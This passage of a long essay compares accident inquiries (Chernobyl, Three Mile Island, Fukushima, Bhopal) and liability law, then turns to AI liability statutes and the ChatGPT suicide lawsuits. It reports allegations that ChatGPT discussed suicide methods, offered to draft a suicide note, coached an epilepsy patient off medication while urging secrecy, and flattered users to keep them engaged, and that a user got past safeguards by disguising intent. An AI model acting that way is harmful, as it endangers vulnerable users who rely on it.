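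Western analysts seem to have been the first to suggest publicly that the rods had contributed. Some had tried to reproduce the power surge from the data released in Vienna and found that steam alone could not account for its strength, so they looked for another cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987. That year a Soviet court sentenced Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had supervised the test, to ten years in prison, and he served about three.

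INSAG-7 also corrected much of the list of broken rules:

| Charge against the operators in INSAG-1 | What INSAG-7 says |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| They switched off the emergency cooling | The chief engineer had approved this, and it probably made no difference |
| They let the power collapse to 30 megawatts | Later reports found no operator error as such |
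| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner |
| They left too few control rods in the core | True, but they didn't know how dangerous this was |

The supposed ban on running below 700 megawatts came from remarks Soviet experts made in conversation during the week after the meeting. The operators thought the minimum number of control rods was meant to help them balance power across the core. The computer that calculated the number stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce it, and it had become unreliable by the time of the test.

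The advisory group still couldn't say for certain what had started the surge. It thought the rods had probably been decisive but argued that this didn't matter, because a fault that could have destroyed the reactor was intolerable whether or not it had done so. That reasoning is sound for judging the designers, but the cause matters more for judging the staff. If the rods caused the surge, the shutdown system that the staff relied on to save the reactor destroyed it.

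### What the operators still had to answer for

INSAG-7 did not clear the operators, and it kept INSAG-1's other conclusions. The test plan called for at least 700 megawatts. When the staff couldn't get the reactor back up to that level, they went ahead at 200 without getting approval, which the advisory group considered their worst failing. They had also pulled out so many control rods that an emergency shutdown would have been too slow even if the rods had been well designed. The emergency cooling had been off for about 11 hours, far longer than the test needed, while the reactor ran at half power. This didn't affect the accident, but it suggests that people at the plant took their safety systems lightly.

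The group's broader explanation was a lack of "safety culture", a term it had coined after the accident for the attitudes and practices that put safety first at a nuclear plant. By 1992 it was applying the term to Soviet designers, manufacturers and regulators as much as to the staff at Chernobyl. This shifted blame to people above the operators but also made it vaguer. The clearest case against anyone above the operators concerns the control rods, because a particular designer knew of a specific danger in them and did not remove it.

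Dyatlov (1995) thought the revision still treated the operators unfairly. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, an article for Nuclear Engineering International, he disputed the group's claim that a high flow of water had left the coolant close to boiling as it entered the core and so made the reactor unstable. He said he had already pointed out the error to the IAEA in 1987. Both Dyatlov and the delegation that the agency believed in 1986 had an interest in the answer.

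The Soviet Union's repairs were better evidence of what its engineers believed than its account in Vienna. INSAG-7 reports that work on improving the other RBMK reactors began immediately after the accident. Engineers put extra neutron absorbers in the cores and made the shutdown system faster. Some of these changes had seemed necessary even before the accident. Repairs don't prove what caused an accident, since a careful owner might fix even minor contributing factors. But one crew's rule-breaking would not by itself be a reason to rebuild the shutdown system of every reactor.

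### What makes a verdict last

The three reports were written under very different conditions:

| | Kemeny Commission | INSAG-1 | INSAG-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to compel evidence | Subpoenas and sworn testimony | None | None |
| Independence from the accused | No full-time executive officials as members | Soviet experts helped to write it | The group's own judgment, but based partly on Soviet reports |
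| Technical resources | Over 60 staff and analyses from national laboratories | A Soviet computer model and visiting experts | Six years of analysis in several countries |
| Rival accounts | Utility, manufacturer, regulator | Soviet delegation | Two Soviet committees, foreign analysts, Dyatlov |
| Time after the accident | 7 months | 5 months | 6½ years |

INSAG-1 took almost as long to appear as the Kemeny report, so time alone doesn't explain the difference. But INSAG's experts worked on it for only a few weeks and had just one account to consider. At Three Mile Island, the companies and the regulator had reasons to contradict one another, and the commission could compel them to testify under oath.

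The Kemeny Commission's finding about blame was also less vulnerable to new facts, because it rested on training records, procedures and memos. Nobody knew the state of the reactor core in October 1979, and the later discovery that half of it had melted changed the estimate of the damage but not that finding. The charges in INSAG-1 depended on how the Chernobyl reactor behaved and what its rules said, and the Soviet government controlled the evidence on both.

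An outside inquiry with no legal powers depends on the companies it is investigating for evidence. The outside reports on the AI agent break-ins of 2026, for example, had to rely on records held by the companies whose agents were involved.

Subpoenas aren't always necessary, though. INSAG-7 corrected INSAG-1 without any, after the Soviet committees had reopened the subject. Fukushima allows a closer comparison because four bodies with very different powers investigated the accident. According to *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013), each was set up partly because its founders distrusted the others. Opposition politicians, for example, feared that the cabinet's committee would blame their party's past governments.

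The private inquiry had the least power of the three. It refused donations from parties directly connected to the accident and avoided working with a university, because power companies gave universities money. It still agreed with the cabinet's committee and parliament's commission that the accident had been preventable. But its finding was not fully independent of the cabinet committee's, because TEPCO did not cooperate with it and it took much of its technical account from that committee's interim report.

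TEPCO's own inquiry was the exception. It concluded that nobody could have foreseen the tsunami, but the company abandoned that conclusion within four months. Eight employees ran the inquiry, with a panel of outside experts to verify their work. The panel's chairman later said that the panel had "no authority". He hadn't attended any of the hundreds of interviews, but he thought TEPCO's people could be trusted "to a certain extent".

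Independence seems to have mattered most for whether an inquiry would blame those in charge. The cabinet's committee was harsh about TEPCO but gentler with the government, and it didn't explain why the regulator had been sure that a reactor containment could not fail in Japan. Parliament's commission was much blunter and called the disaster man-made. But independence didn't make the commission right about everything. Although it had the strongest legal powers of the four inquiries, it was the only one to suspect critical earthquake damage, an idea the new regulator later rejected.

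### Spreading the blame and buying time

Nader made a common complaint about inquiries when he said the Kemeny Commission had worded its report so carefully that it gave no clear answer. He also saw the bipartisan praise from Congress as a bad sign. Inquiries often spread blame over so many organisations that nobody has to resign, and governments can refuse to act until an inquiry reports. The Kemeny Commission itself found some evidence for this view, reporting that people inside and outside the NRC had repeatedly studied the agency in depth, with very little improvement. Carter then rejected the commission's proposal to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, and strengthened the chairman's powers instead.

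Inquiries sometimes spread blame because several parties were at fault. At Three Mile Island, the utility, the manufacturer and the regulator had all failed, and an inquiry that blamed only one of them would have been wrong. But the report needs to describe what each party did. The Kemeny report did so in detail, as did the American commission on the Gulf blowout, even though it summed up its findings as a single failure of management. A finding that blames only "culture" does not identify who should act or what they should do.

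Inquiries may also learn more if they leave punishment to the courts. Yotaro Hatamura, who chaired the cabinet's committee on Fukushima, held his hearings in private because he thought public ones would make it harder to uncover new facts. He may well have been right, but outsiders can't check what witnesses said in private hearings. Parliament's commission held most of its hearings in public but heard some key witnesses in private.

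Chernobyl shows the danger of assigning blame too quickly. Dyatlov had served his sentence by the time the advisory group withdrew some of the charges against him and his colleagues. But governments can act without rushing to a verdict. The Kemeny Commission's members couldn't agree on a moratorium, but they voted unanimously for the interim checks on new plants. They warned that improvements would achieve little if unchanged organisations carried them out with the same attitudes.

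An inquiry also can't make anyone follow its advice once it has disbanded. In December 2012 the Japanese government set up a committee to follow up on the inquiries' recommendations. Its members included the chairmen of all the Fukushima inquiries except TEPCO's. In its first report, three months later, the committee concluded that changes were under way but that many issues remained.

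## How lawsuits shape what companies admit

During an inquiry, the companies involved are usually also preparing for lawsuits, and anything an executive says in public may be used in court. This explains some statements that otherwise look merely evasive. At the Senate hearing three weeks after the Gulf blowout, according to Rowell, Lamar McKay of BP America said, "Liability, blame, fault – put it over here".

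### What a court will hear

American courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) doesn't count a statement as hearsay if the other side made it. For a company, that includes what its authorised spokesmen say and what any employee says about his or her own work while employed there. *Agent Admissions*, a section of a treatise on evidence law, gives the example of a truck driver who hits a car and says, "I'm sorry. I should not have been drinking." Many courts once excluded such remarks because the driver had no authority to speak for the firm, but the modern rule allows them as evidence.

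The rule lets a victim's lawyer read the jury a manager's remark that somebody should have replaced the valve, but it generally doesn't let a company offer its own press release as proof that it was careful. Liability insurers also often forbid their customers to admit fault without permission. So the owners of the ammonia warehouse would probably say they were sorry for what the neighbours had been through, but not for putting off the repair.

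The same rules protect some other decent behaviour:

| What the company does | Can a victim use it to prove fault? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the valve afterwards | No | Yes for other purposes, such as showing that a fix was feasible if the company denies it |
| Offers to settle a disputed claim | No | A court may admit it for other purposes, such as showing that a witness is biased |
| Pays hospital bills | No | The rule protects the payment, not an admission made along with it |
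| Says in public that it was at fault | Yes | None, apart from state apology laws |

Courts give repairs this protection partly because they want companies to make them, and partly because repairs are weak evidence of fault. In 1869 an English judge rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". The protection makes "we have fixed it" one of the safest things a company can say after an accident. It is safer than "nothing could have been done", which may let the victim's lawyer introduce the repair as evidence in reply.

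### Whether an apology costs money

Most American states now have apology laws. The first, which Massachusetts passed in 1986, bars plaintiffs from using expressions of sympathy as evidence of liability. Many of the others cover only doctors and hospitals, and most, like Massachusetts's, protect only sympathy. In California, for example, a jury may not hear "I'm sorry you were hurt" but may hear "it was my fault". British Columbia went further in 2006 and protected apologies that admit fault.

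Whether lawyers are right to fear a full apology depends on how many people it stops from suing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the warehouse's 14 neighbours has a claim worth $100,000. If the company admits nothing, ten sue, each with a 40% chance of winning, and the company can expect to pay $400,000. A full admission that raises that chance to 80% saves the company money only if fewer than five neighbours sue.

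The psychologist and lawyer Jennifer Robbennolt tested how apologies affect settlement in *Apologies and Legal Settlement* (2003). She asked people to imagine that a cyclist had knocked them down and offered to cover their medical bills. Without an apology, 52% would have accepted the offer. That rose to 73% when the cyclist apologized and took responsibility, but fell to 35% when the apology expressed only sympathy. The experiment was small and the injuries were hypothetical. If the result holds outside the laboratory, most apology laws protect expressions of sympathy, the type of apology least likely to lead to a settlement.

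Evidence from real claims comes mostly from medicine, and it is mixed. The University of Michigan's hospitals began disclosing their mistakes and offering compensation in 2001. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims there fell by about a third and lawsuits by almost two-thirds, though they had no comparison group. *Does Sorry Work?* (Ho and Liu, 2011) found that state apology laws led to faster settlements and lower payments for the most severe injuries. But *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) found that the laws made lawsuits more likely for doctors who don't regularly operate and had no substantial effect for surgeons. One explanation it suggests is that an apology tells some patients about a mistake they would never have noticed.

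That could matter a great deal in a case like Facebook's, where users didn't know a stranger's quiz had collected their data, but it shouldn't matter after an oil spill, which everyone has noticed.

### Three phrases with legal meanings

The first phrase is "responsible party", which McKay accepted for BP only with "a" in front of it. Under the U.S. Code's *Elements of liability*, each responsible party for a vessel or facility that spills oil must pay for its removal and for damages. The Congressional Research Service's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA)* explains that this liability is strict, so it doesn't depend on carelessness, and joint and several, so claimants can collect the whole sum from any one responsible party. For an offshore well, the holder of the lease is a responsible party. It can escape liability by proving that a third party was solely to blame, but a contractor doesn't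 count as a third party. Blaming Transocean therefore couldn't have freed BP from the clean-up bill, and BP could accept the title without admitting anything about who caused the blowout. To viewers who didn't know the statute, McKay seemed to half-confess and then take it back.

On 16 April 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ruled that the accident at Three Mile Island was not an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". In the *Determination* (1980), the commissioners wrote that the accident obviously was extraordinary "in ordinary parlance" and that they didn't mean to play it down. But people living near the plant could easily take the ruling as an official verdict that the accident was minor.

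If an accident is classed as an extraordinary occurrence, claimants don't have to prove negligence, the reactor's owner can't argue that claimants contributed to their own injuries, and claimants have longer to sue. Otherwise, ordinary state law applies. Congress created this arrangement in 1966. According to background information that the NRC published in July 1979, the insurers wanted a threshold because they feared "nuisance suits" over small releases.

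To count as extraordinary, an accident has to pass two tests. The first is radiation, for example a possible dose of 20 rem to the whole body of someone outside the plant. The staff put the highest dose anyone received at about 75 millirem, less than a 250th of that. Even someone who had stayed at the most radioactive spot throughout would have received between a twenty-fifth and a quarter of the threshold, depending on the part of the body. The second test is damage outside the plant, such as total losses of $5 million. The NRC had thought the cost of the evacuation might reach that figure, but it made no finding because the accident had already failed the first test. The costs of fear and evacuation, however large, could not make the accident extraordinary without enough radiation.

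Commissioner Victor Gilinsky thought the thresholds reflected an outdated and overly relaxed view of acceptable doses. *Abolishing the "Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence" Threshold of the Price-Anderson Act*, a law journal article, argues for getting rid of them. In July 1979, the campaign group Public Citizen had petitioned for a different ruling. In its *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000), an analyst said sarcastically that neighbours with cancer would be comforted by the news. The headline is somewhat unfair, since the NRC ruled on the accident within nine months but took 21 years to refuse to change the criteria.

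The ruling did leave the owner with more defences, as the group said, but it probably didn't decide the health cases. Claimants have to prove that the accident caused their injuries whether or not it was extraordinary. A federal judge dismissed the residents' claims in 1996 because they couldn't show they had received large enough doses, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal for the ten test cases.

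Japan's no-fault compensation law, passed in 1961, exempts a nuclear operator from liability if the damage came from "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character" or an insurrection. When TEPCO's president called the 2011 tsunami far beyond the company's assumptions, his description was close to the terms of this exemption, though nothing shows that he had it in mind. The government's spokesman ruled out an exemption within two weeks of the disaster, and TEPCO asked for state aid that May without claiming one. In 2012, a Tokyo court found the government's interpretation of the law lawful.

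American oil law has a similar exemption for an "act of God". The U.S. Code's *Oil Pollution Liability and Compensation* limits it to natural events whose effects nobody could have avoided by "due care or foresight". To claim the exemption, a company has to argue that the event was unforeseeable, even if its own engineers privately disagree.

### Union Carbide's saboteur

On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas used to make pesticide, escaped from a plant in the Indian city of Bhopal. The government later counted more than 5,000 deaths, and campaigners estimate three or four times as many. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the Indian firm that ran the plant.

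Both sides agree that water got into a storage tank and set off a violent reaction. Union Carbide's first report, in March 1985, didn't settle how the water got in. The company then hired the consulting firm Arthur D. Little. In 1988 one of the firm's consultants, Ashok Kalelkar, presented his conclusion at an engineering conference in London that a disgruntled worker had removed a pressure gauge and connected a water hose to the tank.

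Indian investigators and many of the workers had a different explanation. Staff had been washing out pipes that evening without inserting a metal disc to block the line, and the water could have run through to the tank. Kalelkar had serious objections to this. The water would have had to pass valves that were reportedly shut, and when investigators later drilled into the lowest part of the connecting pipe, they found it dry. He also said that staff had altered the plant's logs. But he was working for the defendant, he relied on witnesses his side interviewed long after the event, and Union Carbide never had to prove the account against anyone in court.

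Even if Kalelkar was right about the hose, sabotage explains only how the reaction started. The tank's refrigeration had been off for months. The scrubber, meant to neutralise escaping gas, was on standby, and the flare, meant to burn the gas, was out of action because a length of pipe was missing. Union Carbide's defenders reply that none of these could have coped with such a large reaction. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the plant stored so much of the chemical with safeguards that couldn't contain it.

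No civil court decided between the two explanations. In 1986, an American judge sent the victims' lawsuits to India on condition that Union Carbide hand over documents under broad American disclosure rules, but an appeals court struck out that condition as one-sided. In February 1989, India's Supreme Court approved a settlement of $470 million, though the government had sought more than $3 billion. Indian tribunals made awards in over 570,000 cases, or about $800 each at the settlement's 1989 value. The settlement also ended the criminal cases, but the Supreme Court revived them in 1991. In 2010, a court in Bhopal convicted seven former managers of the Indian firm of causing death by negligence.

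An investigation that a company pays for can still be useful evidence, and its findings are more credible when they hurt the company. American courts use similar reasoning when a witness has died or can't testify. They may admit a statement so damaging to the witness's own interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if it was true. TEPCO's admission in October 2012 that it could have taken precautions is good evidence because it hurt TEPCO. Kalelkar's conclusion helped his client, so it needs independent support. BP's report on the Gulf blowout falls in between because it accepted a small part of the blame but, according to Insurance Journal, also previewed how BP would defend itself against lawsuits.

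### What discovery brings out

Lawsuits make companies guarded in public, but they also force them to disclose documents they would not release voluntarily. In discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, a victim's lawyer has powers similar to those of the Kemeny Commission, which investigated the Three Mile Island accident.

Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia, died in 2010 after the ignition switch of her Chevrolet slipped and cut the engine. Her parents sued General Motors (GM), and an engineer working for their lawyer found that the company had changed the switch in later cars without changing the part number. The GM engineer responsible for the switch denied under oath that he had known about the change, but company documents later showed that he had approved it. GM settled with the parents in September 2013 on confidential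 terms. It began recalling cars the following February, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

The Meltons' lawyer knew of the danger months before the public did. Families have good reasons to agree to secrecy, since a trial may take years and they may lose, but it leaves other drivers at risk. The Reuters series *Hidden Injustice* (2019) found that judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health and safety in about half of the 115 largest defective-product cases it examined. Settlements can also require disclosure. Minnesota's 1998 settlement with the tobacco companies, for example, required them to open millions of pages of internal documents to the public.

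When a company settles without admitting wrongdoing, the public record is more complete if the regulator publishes its allegations, as the FTC did with Facebook. But the allegations remain unproved, and the company can keep denying them. Zuckerberg's messages about privacy settings mattered so much because New Mexico took its case to trial.

Discovery also changes what employees write. In 2008 GM trained staff to avoid 69 words and phrases in documents. For example, they were told to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". Some of this advice was sensible, since a careless joke in an e-mail can mislead a jury. But avoiding the word "defect" also makes it harder for engineers to warn their own managers about one.

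### The rules now reaching AI

California's AB 316, passed in October 2025, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (*Civil Code section 1714.46*). *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) quotes the bill's author as calling it "a simple but powerful guardrail".

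AB 316 is simple, but probably less powerful than it sounds. It stops defendants from arguing that a machine caused the harm on its own, which is one of Stone's four causal stories. The law firm Baker Botts says the prohibition took effect on 1 January 2026 and calls it "narrow but targeted". Judges were unlikely to accept the argument anyway. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected what it took to be Air Canada's claim that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own actions. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault, including the user, which leaves room to blame operator error.

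Other state laws require AI companies to disclose safety information. California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, forbids them to mislead the public about catastrophic risks, and gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed that December, allows 72 hours. California's definition covers events such as a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone, so it excludes most harm from ordinary chatbot conversations. Legislators dropped the independent audits that an earlier draft required, and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The reports could still matter in court, because a dated report makes it harder for a company to claim later that it didn't know about an incident.

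The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product, including AI that people use over the internet. Under the directive, victims don't have to prove that the maker was careless, but they must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

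Several provisions bear directly on the arguments in this kind of dispute:

- **Misuse.** Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product. The preamble extends this to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as the foreseeable behaviour of children. Warnings can't make a defective product safe, and a maker can't exclude its liability in its terms of service.
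- **Unexpected behaviour.** According to the preamble, a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. It can still escape by proving that the state of scientific knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may remove this defence.
- **Evidence.** A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure. If the company doesn't comply, the court will presume that the product was defective. The court will also presume a defect or a causal link that is excessively difficult to prove, if the claimant shows that it is likely.
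- **Repairs.** An update doesn't by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. Unlike the American rule, this doesn't keep the update out of evidence.

A legal presumption that a product is unsafe if its maker withholds evidence may matter most in countries where courts have had few powers to order disclosure. A company there that refused to hand over its records of a conversation would have to show from the start that its product was safe.

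The directive also has large gaps. Only individuals can claim, so a company whose computers an AI agent broke into would have to rely on other laws. Privacy violations alone don't count as damage, which would exclude most of what happened to Facebook's users. The directive doesn't treat information as a product, so a chatbot's maker might argue that its answers aren't covered, though that would be hard to reconcile with the express inclusion of AI systems.

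Under this directive, a court may still reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, for example by misusing the product. So when somebody has died after months of talking to a chatbot, the company has a reason to argue about what that person did. An act by a third party doesn't lower the company's liability to the victim, so a company in BP's position couldn't pay a victim less because a contractor had also made mistakes.

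## Whether chatbot deaths come from misuse or from design

OpenAI has already argued in court about the conduct of a user who died. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from southern California, started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), it was the first suit of its kind against the company.

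Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him, presented itself as the only one who understood him, and offered to help him write a suicide note. They say that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide and that ChatGPT's messages mentioned it 1,275 times, but that the company never stopped the conversations. They call his death the predictable result of design choices, not a "glitch or unforeseen edge case".

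OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. Booth (2025), in *ChatGPT firm blames boy’s suicide on ‘misuse’ of its technology*, quotes the company's lawyers blaming any harm on Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". This was partly legal habit, as defendants usually list every defence they might need because a court may not let them add one later. But a lawyer quoted by Tangermann, in *OpenAI Says Boy’s Death Was His Own Fault for Using ChatGPT Wrong*, thought a corporate lawyer should also know which arguments to leave out because of how the public will react.

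OpenAI had described the problem differently on the day the parents sued. It wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also admitted that its filters had sometimes let through content they should have blocked. The company was writing about ChatGPT in general, not Adam, but his parents say he was using ChatGPT for about four hours a day by March 2025, the kind of use in which OpenAI had said the safeguards may weaken.

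By late October 2026 no court had decided who was right. A San Francisco judge had combined the Raine case with about a dozen others that January, so that the parties could share discovery and argue common legal questions once. (The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases in S.F. Superior Court* (2026) counts 12 cases and the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13.) Five of the first eight cases concerned deaths, and the people who died were aged 16 to 48. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asked the public to "reserve judgment" until the facts came out in court.

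### Breaking the rules

The misuse defence is the claim that harm came from using a product in a way its maker forbade or couldn't foresee. Forbidding a use is very different from being unable to foresee it. OpenAI can easily show that it forbade what Adam did. Davies (2025), in *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot*, reports OpenAI's argument that he shouldn't have used ChatGPT without his parents' consent or bypassed its protective measures. The terms also prohibited using it for suicide or self-harm.

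It is much harder to argue that OpenAI couldn't foresee this misuse. The company says it has trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, so it expected people to ask for them. Breaches of the age rule also seem common. The Florida Attorney General, who has sued OpenAI separately, alleges that ChatGPT has tens of thousands of users under 13. Under California law, a maker is generally still liable for misuse it could reasonably have foreseen, though a jury can reduce damages if the user was partly at fault.

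OpenAI's better argument is that Adam repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past warnings, a claim reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. His own actions contributed to the failure if he got harmful answers only by lying about why he was asking. But if the safeguards weakened over thousands of messages, they would have failed an honest user too. The transcripts should show which happened. OpenAI submitted them under seal, and by December 2025 the family had chosen to keep only part of them secret.

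OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. This is good evidence that the safeguard worked in some sense, but it also means that the system detected the danger each time and the conversations went on. Facebook's rules for developers protected it less than it hoped because it had rarely enforced them, and OpenAI has a similar problem if it kept serving a user whose messages it had flagged 200 times. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, says the company is blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management (2025)).

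### The vulnerable user and the missing comparison

OpenAI's other explanation is that Adam was already in danger. Its lawyers say he told ChatGPT that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that people he turned to for help had ignored him. A jury should know this, but ChatGPT may still have contributed to his death, since a bad answer may do the most harm to people already at risk.

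Some of the newer suits don't fit this explanation. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, died by suicide in April 2026. His parents sued OpenAI that October, and Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents them, says he had no history of mental health problems. They allege that ChatGPT drew him from questions about Stoic philosophy into believing that life was suffering. The family also says that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. Even if this account is accurate, it is weak evidence against ChatGPT, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that over half of the people who died by suicide in 27 states had no known mental health condition.

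Sceptics also object more generally that a chat log in these cases records what a person and a program wrote, but not what the person would have done without the program. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and at the world's average rate, about 1,400 of them would die by suicide each week. Many would have recent conversations on their phones, some of them about suicide, even if ChatGPT had no effect or prevented some deaths. Families also sue over the worst conversations and not over those that helped, so the lawsuits can't show whether chatbots raise the suicide rate. That would take a comparison between similar people who did and didn't use them.

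But a court deciding one case doesn't need to know the overall rate. In California, the question is whether the product was a substantial factor in the harm. A log in which a chatbot discourages a boy from letting his family notice is some evidence that it was, and better evidence than a log in which he only looked up facts.

The causal chain is easiest to follow in the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, because doctors can measure a drug dose, unlike despair. Her parents allege that ChatGPT wrote a schedule that cut her seizure medication from 400 milligrams a day to nothing in about 25 days and urged her not to tell her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports their claim that the drug in her blood was at a fifth of the lowest effective level. Her neurologist told the *New York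 Times* that he would not have recommended stopping the drug. The medical examiner recorded a sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which Khaama Press' *Parents Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Epilepsy Medication Advice* (2026) calls a recognised complication of the condition. Such deaths also occur in patients who take their medication, so OpenAI can argue that she might have died anyway.

People who survived may also have to show a physical injury. Two of the suits filed in October 2026, by Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of conversation with ChatGPT led to psychosis, from which both are recovering. *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a Mondaq article by defence-side lawyers, cites *De Leon v. DraftKings*, a gambling case in which a federal judge dismissed claims about addiction because New York law required a physical injury. California's rules may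 differ, but the case shows how a claim can survive early arguments about design and still fail on an ordinary requirement such as physical injury.

### Rare and many

In August 2025 OpenAI admitted that there had been instances where GPT-4o, the model Adam used, "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", and called them rare. Two months later it published estimates of how many people show such signs, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Tuquero (2025), a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, converted two of the percentages into numbers of people, and the third follows in the same way:

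| Signs in a given week | Share of users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI and its critics can each quote an accurate figure from the same page. The company calls conversations that raise mental health concerns "extremely rare", and one user in about 670 is a small share. That share is still 1.2 million people, about the population of Dallas.

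The estimates are uncertain because, as OpenAI explains, even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones when a condition is rare. If nine in ten of the people flagged for suicidal intent were flagged by mistake, 120,000 a week would remain. The figures also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because they count people in distress, most of whom were probably in distress before they opened ChatGPT.

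That requires knowing how often ChatGPT fails the people who show these signs. Failures can be very rare among all conversations and still common among conversations about suicide, and a person in danger needs to know the second rate. OpenAI hasn't published it. It has published results on deliberately difficult test conversations, but warns that these don't represent ordinary use. If ChatGPT gave a harmful answer to a hypothetical 1% of the 1.2 million, that would be 12,000 people a week. Any plausible rate gives a number too large for OpenAI to treat such failures as unforeseen.

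### Whether the fixes worked

OpenAI's remaining argument is that it has improved the safeguards. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, and said in October that its latest update had cut unsatisfactory answers by 65% to 80% across several kinds of sensitive conversation. In February 2026 it withdrew GPT-4o from the consumer app. It also began letting adults name someone whom the company may alert (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI later reported that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases had improved by a further 39% with its newer GPT-5.5 Instant.

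These are real changes, though the families may be able to use them in court. American courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of fault, but California's Supreme Court held in 1974 that the state's version of this rule doesn't cover strict product liability claims. OpenAI also measured most of the gains itself, and its own tests show why such claims need checking. In August 2025, it said GPT-5 had reduced poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. In October, it tested GPT-5 on over 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health and found that the earlier version had behaved as intended in only 27% of them, compared with 92% for an updated version. The company had therefore announced an improvement in August without knowing how much was still wrong, although the 27% doesn't mean that most users got bad answers, because OpenAI had chosen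 the tests to be hard. Clinicians who rated the answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even the 92% depends on whose judgment the test follows.

Between those two announcements, on 14 October 2025, Altman posted that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax restrictions in most cases. He said ChatGPT would act like a friend for users who wanted it to.

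The Habib case could be the most damaging to this defence. According to the family's account in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), Mathias had used ChatGPT only occasionally for nearly three years, so the weakening of safeguards in very long conversations may not explain his death. His parents say that on 30 March 2026 he asked ChatGPT about ending his life. GPT-4o had been removed from the app six weeks earlier, so if the allegations are right, OpenAI can't attribute his death to that retired model. Parental alerts had existed for six months, but his parents received none, and he died 23 days later. The alerts work only if parents link their account to their child's, so the case may depend partly on whether the Habibs had done so.

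### The case against the design

The plaintiffs' counterframe is that ChatGPT has a design defect, meaning the fault lies in how OpenAI designed it rather than in how people used it. They say GPT-4o flattered users, agreed with them and behaved like a friend because that kept them talking. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports the Raines' claim that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market to make billions. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the Raines note in their complaint that OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion after the release.

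The valuation is weak evidence of motive, since investors had many reasons to value OpenAI more highly in those months. OpenAI says its goal "isn't to hold people's attention". Internal documents could settle the question of motive, as Zuckerberg's messages did much to establish what he knew about Facebook's privacy settings.

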